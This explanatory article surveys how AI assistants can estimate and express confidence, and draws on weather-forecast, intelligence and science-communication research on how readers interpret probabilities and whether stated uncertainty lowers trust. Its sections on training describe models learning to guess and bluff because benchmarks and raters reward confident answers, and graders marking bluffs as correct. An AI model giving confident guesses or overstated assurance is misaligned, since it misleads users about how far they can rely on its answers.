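Poelitz and colleagues examined what makes stated uncertainty rise and fall in three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They measured it by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads probability over the pieces. As instructions went from over-specified to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Entropy rose from 1.29, equivalent to an even split among about four pieces, to 2.77, equivalent to an even split among about sixteen. The models were too uncertain with the most detailed instructions,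 where they made no errors, but their uncertainty did rise as errors became more common.

Entropy hardly changed when the set contained other pieces that fitted the description, although these raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. A chatbot with a comparable failure would become less sure when a question is vague, but not when a clear question could refer to either of two painters with the same name. Overall, entropy separated right from wrong placements with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66, depending on the model.

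These numbers come from a task of identifying pictures from descriptions, so they may not carry over to factual questions, and OpenAI has released newer models since. But they are a reason to test a model's stated confidence on the kind of question its users will ask. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues got better confidence estimates by prompting models to reason first, or by prompting them for several answers and combining these.

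### Agreement among repeated answers

Most assistants choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A developer can ask the question ten times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence figure. If seven of the ten answers are 23:40, the figure is 0.7. Farquhar, Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers by meaning before they measured the variation, so that "23:40" and "twenty to midnight" counted as the same answer.

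Asking a model the same question several times can expose pure guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer looked confident, but the disagreement among them showed that the model was guessing.

Agreement between answers doesn't reveal errors that the model makes consistently. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1. At least five trials therefore gave the same wrong number, and the method would have given that number a confidence of 0.5 or more. If a misconception is widespread in the training text, the model could repeat it in all ten trials.

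Small samples also make the figure imprecise. If the model gives an answer half the time, that answer will appear seven or more times in about one of every six sets of ten samples. More samples would fix this, but the developer already pays to generate ten answers for each one the user sees.

### A separately trained estimator

The remaining method is to train a second model to predict whether the assistant's answer is right. The developer collects thousands of questions with known answers, records which ones the assistant gets right, and trains the second model on the results. Its input may be only the question and answer, or may also include the assistant's activations, the numbers the assistant computes internally while producing its answer. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of accuracy in those activations.

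An estimator can be useful without having the right answer. For example, it can learn that the assistant is usually wrong about the birthdays of obscure scientists. It can also learn about errors the assistant makes consistently, which repeated sampling misses, as long as the training questions include examples of them.

That condition is also its main weakness. Poelitz and colleagues note that calibration methods depend on having suitable data. An estimator trained on trivia may be badly wrong about tax law, and one trained on last year's assistant may flag mistakes that the new version no longer makes. Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to word a complaint, have no answer key. A developer can have another language model grade the answers instead, but Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as correct. The estimator would then learn to give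 high confidence to convincing bluffs.

### One figure for a long answer

All four methods work best when an answer makes one claim. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole answer to have a 95% chance of being right, each claim would need a chance of about 99.5%.

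If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the errors may not be independent. If the assistant took all ten claims from one source, they might all be right or all be wrong together, and the whole answer would then be right 95% of the time. If no answer ever contained more than one error, the chance would be only 50%. A developer who knows only the figures for the individual claims can't tell where between 50% and 95% the chance for the whole answer lies.

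The user couldn't tell from any of those figures which claim to check. She might reject an answer labeled "60% sure" even though, on average, 9.5 out of 10 claims in it are correct, or accept one labeled "95% sure" that contains a wrong dose. She would need a separate figure for each claim, especially the dose.

These methods also become unreliable for long answers. If every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.95, multiplying the probabilities gives only about 0.00004. The product is so low because an answer of that length can be phrased in many ways. Ten samples of a long answer will almost never match completely, so the developer has to split them into claims and compare those. Mistakes in the splitting then cause errors in the confidence figures.

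### Why training can produce undue assurance

Some errors arise in pretraining, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues showed that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers grade them.

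Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right, and scores 76. A developer who chooses by score will pick the second model, even though it gave 24 wrong answers.

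Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair answer with invented facts. They concluded that adding a few tests for false statements would not help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

#### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

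Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t with each question and to take off points for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the announced threshold.

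A threshold of 0.5 implies a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 implies a penalty of 9. For 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The table shows the rule applied to the two models.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 70 | 73.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

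Guessing still raises the expected score at a threshold of 0.1, because the guesses are right 20% of the time. The threshold works like the user's action threshold. If an error takes up ten minutes and a check takes two, the threshold is 80%, which corresponds to a penalty of 4 points. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between users and applications. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can do well at all thresholds by adjusting when it abstains. Exams such as India's engineering entrance tests already penalise errors in this way, and the American SAT used to.

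This rule teaches a model when not to answer, but not what percentage to state. Training with the Brier score, where lower is better, can teach it that. A model that is right with probability p and states confidence s has an expected score of p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is lowest when s equals p. If its true chance of being right is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 100% gives 0.40.

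The argument about grading is mathematically simple and hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the confidence of today's assistants comes from grading. The count of benchmarks shows what developers compete on, but not exactly what they reward in training. A developer can penalise errors in training even if the public tests stay the same.

#### What human raters reward

Developers also train models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A rater who can't check the facts may prefer the answer that sounds more confident. If enough raters do, the assistant learns to sound confident whether or not it is likely to be right.

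*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the causes of overconfidence and describes human-feedback training as rewarding confident responses regardless of correctness. Poelitz and colleagues cite a similar argument by Zhou and colleagues that this training penalises expressions of uncertainty. The claim is plausible, but harder for outsiders to check than the one about benchmarks, because anyone can read a benchmark's marking rules while developers keep most of their raters' comparisons private. Kalai and colleagues note that human feedback has also reduced the rate at which models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The same training could make a model right more often and also make its remaining errors sound more assured.

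### What developers ask of their models

The developers' own rules conflict with these incentives. The first Model Spec, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours. An update on August 18, 2026 added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A confidence figure can be irrelevant when a premise is false. If the traveller's station has closed, she needs to be told that rather than how sure the assistant is of the departure time.

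The honesty value in the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec covers uncertainty, and under a new section on human oversight, models should make errors and risks visible. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules and left style more to users' preferences, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz noted that the Spec's guidelines, its lowest tier of rules, are still weak defaults that context can override.

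Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude's uncertainty should be calibrated and based on evidence and sound reasoning. The constant "79% sure" would meet the first requirement but not the second, because it doesn't vary with the evidence for each answer.

OpenAI wrote, in a passage KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In puzzle experiments with models older than the October edition, Poelitz and colleagues found a wide gap between the uncertainty models reported when asked and the uncertainty they expressed unprompted. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The models still placed a piece on most of the turns where their stated beliefs were least certain, and they were often wrong.

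## What readers take a confidence figure or phrase to mean

Even if answers labelled "70% sure" are right 70% of the time, a traveller who reads "The last train leaves at 23:40 (70% sure)" can misunderstand the label in two ways. She may misread the probability, for example by treating 70% as near certainty. Or she may understand the probability but misread the event it refers to. She might think the figure covers the departure time, the chance that the train runs tonight, or the share of the assistant's whole reply that is correct.

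A developer has some reason to use words instead of figures if people misread probabilities. But switching to words won't help if people misunderstand which event the figure refers to, so the developer then has to state the event explicitly.

### A 30% chance of what?

By 1980 some American meteorologists wanted to drop percentages from public rain forecasts because surveys had found that many people couldn't explain them. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) objected that those surveys had tested only whether people understood the event being forecast, and had never tested forecasts in words. They gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper.

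On one question, 39% of respondents correctly said that a 30% forecast means a 30% chance of measurable rain at any one point, such as their own house. Another 56% said it means a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. Under that reading, if rain usually wets only half the area, the chance at a typical house would be 15%, not 30%.

The same people understood the probabilities much better. When asked about an 80% forecast, 90% of them picked the right meaning. For a 20% forecast, 65% correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against rain, and another 21% chose rain on "exactly 2" of 10 such occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly".

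When the forecast was "precipitation is likely today", only 28% identified the event correctly, compared with 39% when the forecast gave a percentage. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gave no reason to think that removing the number would reduce confusion. Murphy and colleagues recommended keeping the percentages and teaching the public what they refer to.

In Eugene, only 3% thought the figure meant the share of the time it would rain, and 3% thought it meant the share of the area, the two misreadings that Fischhoff later stressed. Later surveys found these mistakes more often. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities a similar question (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). In New York, about two-thirds chose the meteorologists' meaning, which the survey worded as rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens,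 only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Some people in New York and Berlin said the figure meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

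People who take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain 30% of the time are certain that it will rain, so one would expect them to take more precautions. In the five cities the difference was small. Those who chose the meteorologists' meaning would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, against 54% for those who chose time and 51% for those who chose area. The psychologist Susan Joslyn also found that students in the Pacific Northwest who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

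Some of the apparent misunderstanding comes from the wording of the questionnaires. When Morss and colleagues asked Americans two differently worded questions about the same kind of forecast, 29% got one right and 19% the other, but only 7% got both right. *Not as gloomy as we thought* attributes this to the phrase "days like tomorrow", which people found hard to understand and picture. When the researchers replaced it with a reference to 30% of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", 67% of those who picked one of the listed meanings chose the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier sample. The true gain may be smaller, because 29% of people in a pilot misread the new wording as referring to a number of forecasters.

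### Words for odds

Words also leave the size of the probability unclear, even among specialists. In 1951, American analysts working together on an estimate agreed to call an attack "a serious possibility". Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* recounts that a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shook the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He began to wonder whether they had really agreed on anything in five months of estimates.

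Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of phrases and odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out combinations such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision, and argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent conceded the point about readers and gave up the idea of printing the table in every estimate. Wark reported a survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

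The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a table defining the probability phrases in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. David Budescu and his colleagues tested these terms in an international survey. Participants, who could consult the table, read eight sentences from an IPCC report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability that each phrase conveyed. Ho, Budescu and colleagues reanalysed the answers in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). Only 27% of best estimates in Britain and 25% in Australia fell within the IPCC's ranges.

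Ho and colleagues then built lexicons from what people understood the phrases to mean. In their more successful method, they worked out how well people thought each probability fitted each phrase, averaged the results, and assigned each probability to the phrase that fitted it best. The table compares the ranges they got from Americans with those in three official lexicons.

| Phrase | IPCC | US National Intelligence Council | UK Defence Intelligence | American readers |
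|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |

The readers' version worked better on new audiences, but it still matched only 50% of best estimates in Britain and 45% in Australia. Results were better among professionals. Ho and colleagues used ratings from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to make a lexicon that matched 79% of British analysts' judgements, compared with 53% for the official American lexicon and 56% for the official British one.

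A lexicon based on ordinary usage also has wide ranges. In the running example with ten-minute errors, the user's action threshold was 80%. "Very likely", as readers understand it, could mean 76% or 99%, so the phrase alone doesn't tell her whether to check.

Interpretations of the same phrase also vary more between people than within one person. According to the reviews that van der Bles and colleagues cite, one person may consistently take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%, although some studies find that the same person's reading shifts with the context. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may read "unlikely" differently for a side effect of an ordinary painkiller and for one of an experimental treatment for a deadly disease. If an assistant tells two people that an answer is "likely" to be right, one may check it and the other accept it, even if an error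 would have the same consequences for both.

### "Fifty-fifty"

"Fifty-fifty" seems to name an exact number, but Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have pointed out that people also say it when they mean "I don't know". The Canadian analysts' ratings hint that "even chance" is read somewhat loosely too. Its best fit averaged 48%, but the standard deviation was 24 points, so for many of the analysts the best fit was well away from 50%.

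Readers may take "50% sure" to mean that an answer has an even chance of being right or that the assistant has no idea, and these can be very different. Suppose the last train could leave at any of ten times. If the assistant has no idea which, a guess has a 10% chance of being right, and calling it "fifty-fifty" overstates that chance fivefold. If the assistant has good evidence for 23:40 and is right half the time, "50% sure" is accurate and informative, because 23:40 is then much more likely than any other single time. A traveller who thinks the figure means "I don't know" would miss that information. An assistant that has no basis for an answer should therefore say so in plain words and keep 50% for answers that are right about half the time.

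### Four readings of "85% confident"

Chatbot users have no agreed definition of what a confidence figure or phrase means. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans who used AI tools at least weekly, before running a larger survey and an experiment. They showed the interviewees mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects, with confidence shown as high or low, as 85% or 30%, or in the wording of the answer.

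All eight participants thought it important to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the response was correct. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

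Users may have different reasons to check an answer, or no reason, depending on how they read its confidence label. The table applies each reading to an answer with ten claims labelled "85% confident".

| What the user takes 85% to be | What follows if she is right | What she should check |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | 15 in 100 such answers contain an error | The answer, if an error would cost more than about seven times as much as a check |
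| The share of the answer that is right | One or two of the ten claims are wrong | Any claim that she intends to act on, if an error in it would be costly |
| Fidelity to a source | Most of the answer matches the source, which may itself be wrong | The quality of the source, and whatever didn't come from it |
| Proof of checking | The system has done the work | Nothing |

Someone who takes a confidence figure to mean the share of the answer that is right makes the same kind of mistake as someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the day. She is certain that the answer contains an error and unsure only where it is, which could lead her to check an answer that is probably right throughout.

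Believing that the system has already checked its answer is more dangerous. If 85% is the true chance of being right and an error would waste an hour, skipping a two-minute check loses nine minutes on average. Warren and colleagues likewise warn that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check too little.

With only eight participants, the study can show that a reading exists but not how common it is. All were under 30, and three were under 18. The mock-ups may also have suggested some of the readings. One screen included an explanation that the confidence rating reflected the quality of the sources, and a version that expressed confidence in its wording included a statement that reliable sources agreed. The confusion is still understandable, because a confidence figure may come from repeated sampling, a separate estimator or another method, and users can't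 tell from the label "85% confident" which method was used or whether the developer has tested the figure against the actual rate of success.

### Numbers against words

The case for numbers is strongest when readers need to know how large a probability is. "70%" is much less ambiguous than "likely", and the students in Eugene understood percentages well. Two-thirds of them preferred a numerical forecast, while a quarter preferred words. Most of the eight chatbot users preferred percentages to "high" or "low", especially for health questions, though some found percentages vague because nobody had explained what they measured.

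Ho and colleagues note that people overwhelmingly choose words over numbers when they express uncertainty themselves, partly because they fear false precision. That fear is reasonable when an AI developer has only a rough measure of confidence, because a model that writes "73%" after a crude estimate may mislead users more than one that writes "probably".

OpenAI prefers phrases such as "I think" and "It might be", which avoid false precision but don't show how large the doubt is. In Kent's scheme, "might" was a synonym for "possible" and had no odds attached, while "we believe" meant "probable", or around 75%. Kent hoped that readers would come to understand "we think" as "probable" too. Chatbot users have no reason to know these conventions, and may take both of OpenAI's phrases as politeness.

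Readers can also misunderstand numbers, including ranges. Ho and colleagues point out that a reader may take a figure as exact, approximate, a minimum or a maximum. In an experiment by Johnson and Slovic, which van der Bles and colleagues describe, people read that a chemical in drinking water gave them a one in a million chance of cancer, and that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half thought the highest figure was the correct one.

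Ho and colleagues recommend combining a phrase with a numerical range when the evidence doesn't justify a number alone. An assistant could write "likely (60–80%)". The range keeps a reader from taking "likely" to mean 95%, and the writer can narrow it when the evidence is better. But neither the phrase nor the range specifies which event is likely. Fischhoff complained in *Issues in Science and Technology* that experts attach vague words to vague events, such as "environmental damage", and may then blame the audience for missing the message.

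### Naming the event

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that forecasters always state what a percentage refers to. A 30% forecast would come with a note that at least a trace of rain falls on three out of ten occasions when meteorologists make this prediction, and that the figure doesn't describe how long, where or how much it will rain.

The evidence for such notes is mixed. In Joslyn's third experiment, students who saw the chance of no rain next to the chance of rain were significantly less likely to make mistakes about time and area, according to the University of Washington, probably because it is hard to believe that rain is certain after reading that there may be none. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, tested a fuller explanation in two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States. Naming the class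 of cases behind the percentage helped only when the forecast also specified the area. Replacing the percentage with words didn't help, which agrees with the result from Eugene. *Not as gloomy as we thought* describes the gains from earlier attempts to clarify the forecast as slight at best.

Explanations can also be wrong. In 2002 the Dutch weather service told readers on its website that a higher percentage meant more certainty among meteorologists, and then matched the percentages to how many regions would get rain. Several Italian websites had correct explanations, but most of the people Gigerenzer and colleagues questioned in Milan still misread the forecast. The researchers didn't establish how many of them had seen those sites, so this is weak evidence against explanations placed beside the forecast.

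The equivalent for an AI answer would be to name the claim, give the chances that it is right and wrong, and rule out the most harmful misreading. The assistant could write: "There is a 70% chance that 23:40 is the right time for the last train and a 30% chance that it is wrong. I have not checked today's timetable." The second sentence is for users who would otherwise assume that the assistant had checked the timetable. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a confidence score represents and how the system derives it, and one of their participants wanted the chatbot to highlight the parts that needed checking. Their interviews didn't test whether either change would correct a misreading, so the best evidence for naming the event still comes from rain forecasts.

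A developer who closely follows the example of weather forecasts would also have to state which past answers the percentage is based on. "About seven in ten answers with this label are right" may be true across all topics but false for train times. If the developer has enough past answers about train times, they should calculate the figure from those and state that in the label.

Readers would tire of such detail after every sentence of a long reply, so a developer could include it only for the claims where an error would do the most harm.

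## Whether admitting uncertainty costs a source its trust

Believing a particular answer is different from trusting its source. A traveller who reads "The last train leaves at 23:40 (70% sure)" and understands the figure should rely less on that time than if she had read the plain answer. This is the purpose of the label, and it is a step towards calibrated reliance. But if the label makes her think the assistant is incompetent, she will also discount its next answer, which may be marked 95% and deserve her confidence. This loss of trust can reduce her reliance on everything the assistant produces.

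The worry that admitting uncertainty reduces trust has prominent support. In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine wrote that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty" and that disclosing it can sometimes make scientists seem less authoritative. Osman and colleagues argued that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) quoted both views in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* and tested them in five experiments with 5,780 people.

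### A range and a verbal caveat

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The control text on unemployment gave one figure, an estimated 1,484,000 people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their trust in the number and in the writers of the report.

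The verbal caveat lowered average trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51, and average trust in the writers from 4.55 to 4.19. With the range, trust in the number was 4.31 and trust in the writers was 4.58, and neither differed significantly from the control group.

The researchers ran three more online experiments and pooled the results of all four. The table gives each effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings.

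| | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal caveat | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.55 means that about 71% of the control group trusted the number more than the average reader of the caveat did. For trust in the source, the equivalent figure is 58% with the caveat and 51% with the range, where 50% would mean no difference. Both formats reduced trust in the number more than trust in its source. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain, especially for someone who had thought it was exact.

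It is less clear that readers adjusted their trust by the right amount. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news article saying unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" lowered trust in the number by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, even though the true fall might have been almost nothing or nearly twice the stated figure. Writing the same margin as "±99,000" lowered trust by about half a point, but a ± margin had no significant effect in the fourth experiment, on migration, so the difference between the two notations may not be reliable. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. The researchers suggest that, without context, readers couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow.

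This weakens the case for ranges as a confidence indicator. A range that leaves trust intact is good for the source's reputation, but it helps the reader only if she trusts a number with a wide range less than one with a narrow range. Adding a single word such as "estimated" or "around" did even less, with no detectable effect on how uncertain the number seemed or how much people trusted it.

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website on October 15, 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of an article on the labour market, in which unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw "3.9%" alone (3.56 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale). Trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did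 not change significantly.

The BBC experiment had a realistic setting, but its participants were self-selected and already trusted the statisticians, rating their trust at 5.28 out of 7 on average. The researchers also left out the explicit caveat, so the experiment doesn't show whether the format that reduced trust the most online would do the same on a news site.

#### Twelve countries in the pandemic

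*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries in the spring of 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others saw a caveat much like the earlier one. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the caveat lowered it by 0.26. The caveat also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.12 points, but the range had no significant effect on trust in them. A sample this large can reveal differences that are too small to matter much in practice.

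In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues compared uncertainty about the present with uncertainty about the future, which people might forgive more readily because nobody can know it. They showed 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The caveat again lowered trust in the number, but neither the caveat nor the range affected trust in the source, whether the number was current or a forecast. People who saw a range did not rate the number as more uncertain than the control group did, even when the forecast ran from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day. The range may have left trust unchanged because many readers took little notice of it.

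All these texts expressed direct uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the number itself. Readers may react differently to doubts about the quality of the evidence, which Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) studied in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*.

### What the wider literature shows

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared trust in a source with and without stated uncertainty. It found no overall effect, and 23 of the 28 studies had null results. The pooled average is better evidence than the number of null results, because a study with 200 people in each group would detect a true effect of d = 0.1 only about one time in six. Most such studies would find nothing even if stated uncertainty slightly lowered trust.

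Many studies in the synthesis also had flawed control conditions. To measure how uncertainty affects trust, researchers need a comparison text that contains none. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), the control texts in 18 of the 28 studies expressed some uncertainty, through words such as "about" or "maybe". The first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues had this flaw ("an estimated 1,484,000"), and so did the experiment in 12 countries ("about 17%"). Such studies compare a little uncertainty with more, which could hide an effect.

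Kerr and colleagues kept "about" in every version so that the sentence read naturally, and cited the earlier finding that such single words don't affect ratings. This reasonably justifies using "about", but is a weaker justification for "maybe". In the third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, the control text had no such word, and still none of the formats significantly lowered trust in the source.

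Control texts also differed in whether they left uncertainty out ("The last train leaves at 23:40") or claimed certainty ("The last train definitely leaves at 23:40"). The same hedge could seem to reduce trust when compared with one of these sentences but not the other, so an average across both kinds of study is hard to interpret. Dries and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the seven studies in which the control text expressed no uncertainty and the versions were otherwise identical. They again found no overall effect, although seven studies may not be enough to rule out a small one. Most of the 28 studies also used fictitious messages with no real communicator, so participants had no existing trust in the source to lose.

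#### Gaps, disagreements and margins of error

Another synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), covered 43 articles and divided uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty, in their terms, is a gap in what science knows. Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or between findings. Technical uncertainty comes from the limits of measurements and methods, and is usually expressed as a range or a probability. The examples in the table show how an AI assistant might express each type.

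| Type | Example | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | "Nobody has tested this drug on children" | +0.09 | Not significant |
| Consensus | "Specialists disagree about this drug" | Not significant | −0.12 |
| Technical | "The drug helps 20% to 30% of patients" | Not significant | −0.15 |

Credibility here means trust in the information or its source, and attitudes are favourable or unfavourable views of the subject, such as a drug. A reader who learns that specialists disagree about a drug may therefore trust the assistant as much as before but think less of the drug.

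All of these effects are small, and the one for technical uncertainty and attitudes rests on only three results. Guo, Liu and Chen also grouped caveats such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower" with ranges as technical uncertainty, although van der Bles and colleagues had found that the two affect trust differently. This grouping may partly explain why an earlier review, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), was more favourable to numbers. Across 48 publications, Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had only positive or null effects. Most of the negative effects came from reports of disagreement, which never had a positive effect.

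In an experiment on a medicine's effectiveness in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, participants also found sources less credible when their information conflicted than when it was ambiguous. The average ratings were 38 and 49, a difference of half a standard deviation. The experiment measured the credibility of the conflicting sources, so it doesn't show whether users would also think less of an assistant for telling them that two websites disagree.

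### Different readers, opposite reactions

Even when the average effect on trust is near zero, some people may trust the source more and others less. In the experiments that van der Bles and colleagues reviewed in 2019, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. One person may also have mixed feelings. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but, at least to some people, less competent.

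Readers' prior beliefs explain some of the variation. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) first asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. Half of the texts included a verbal statement of uncertainty and the reason for it. A second experiment, with 1,001 Americans, used the same design to study beliefs about extreme weather and evidence on whether hurricanes had become more frequent.

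Stated uncertainty lowered people's trust in the information when the evidence agreed with what they already thought, and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. The researchers suggest that uncertainty makes welcome evidence fit a person's beliefs less well and unwelcome evidence fit them better.

In the hurricane experiment, when the text stated no uncertainty, each standard deviation increase in agreement between the evidence and people's beliefs was associated with 0.50 standard deviations more trust in the information. When the text stated uncertainty, the increase in trust was only about 0.10, so trust depended very little on whether people liked the conclusion. Climate sceptics and believers reacted the same way to evidence that contradicted their beliefs, so the reaction was caused by the contradiction rather than by a particular opinion about the climate.

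Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern in 2020, even for migration. Dries and colleagues suggest that the 2020 texts were not controversial enough, because readers' prior beliefs had little effect on how much they trusted the texts.

Some participants also took stated uncertainty into account even though it lowered their trust in the text. They already thought that extreme weather had increased, and then read that hurricanes had become more frequent. Stated uncertainty made them trust the text less and made them less likely to believe that hurricanes had increased. A developer who judged a confidence indicator by trust ratings alone would count the lower trust as a failure, although the readers had used the information as intended.

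Culture may matter too, but the evidence is thin. Guo, Liu and Chen found that stated uncertainty lowered credibility in countries where people tend to feel threatened by the unknown (d = −0.15) and had no effect elsewhere. Most of their samples from such countries came from the multi-country work by Kerr and colleagues. In that work, giving a range had an unusually large effect on trust in the number in South Korea, but nothing similar appeared in Japan or France, where people also tend to feel threatened by the unknown. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, suggest that among knowledgeable audiences, trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as the audience tolerates.

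### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

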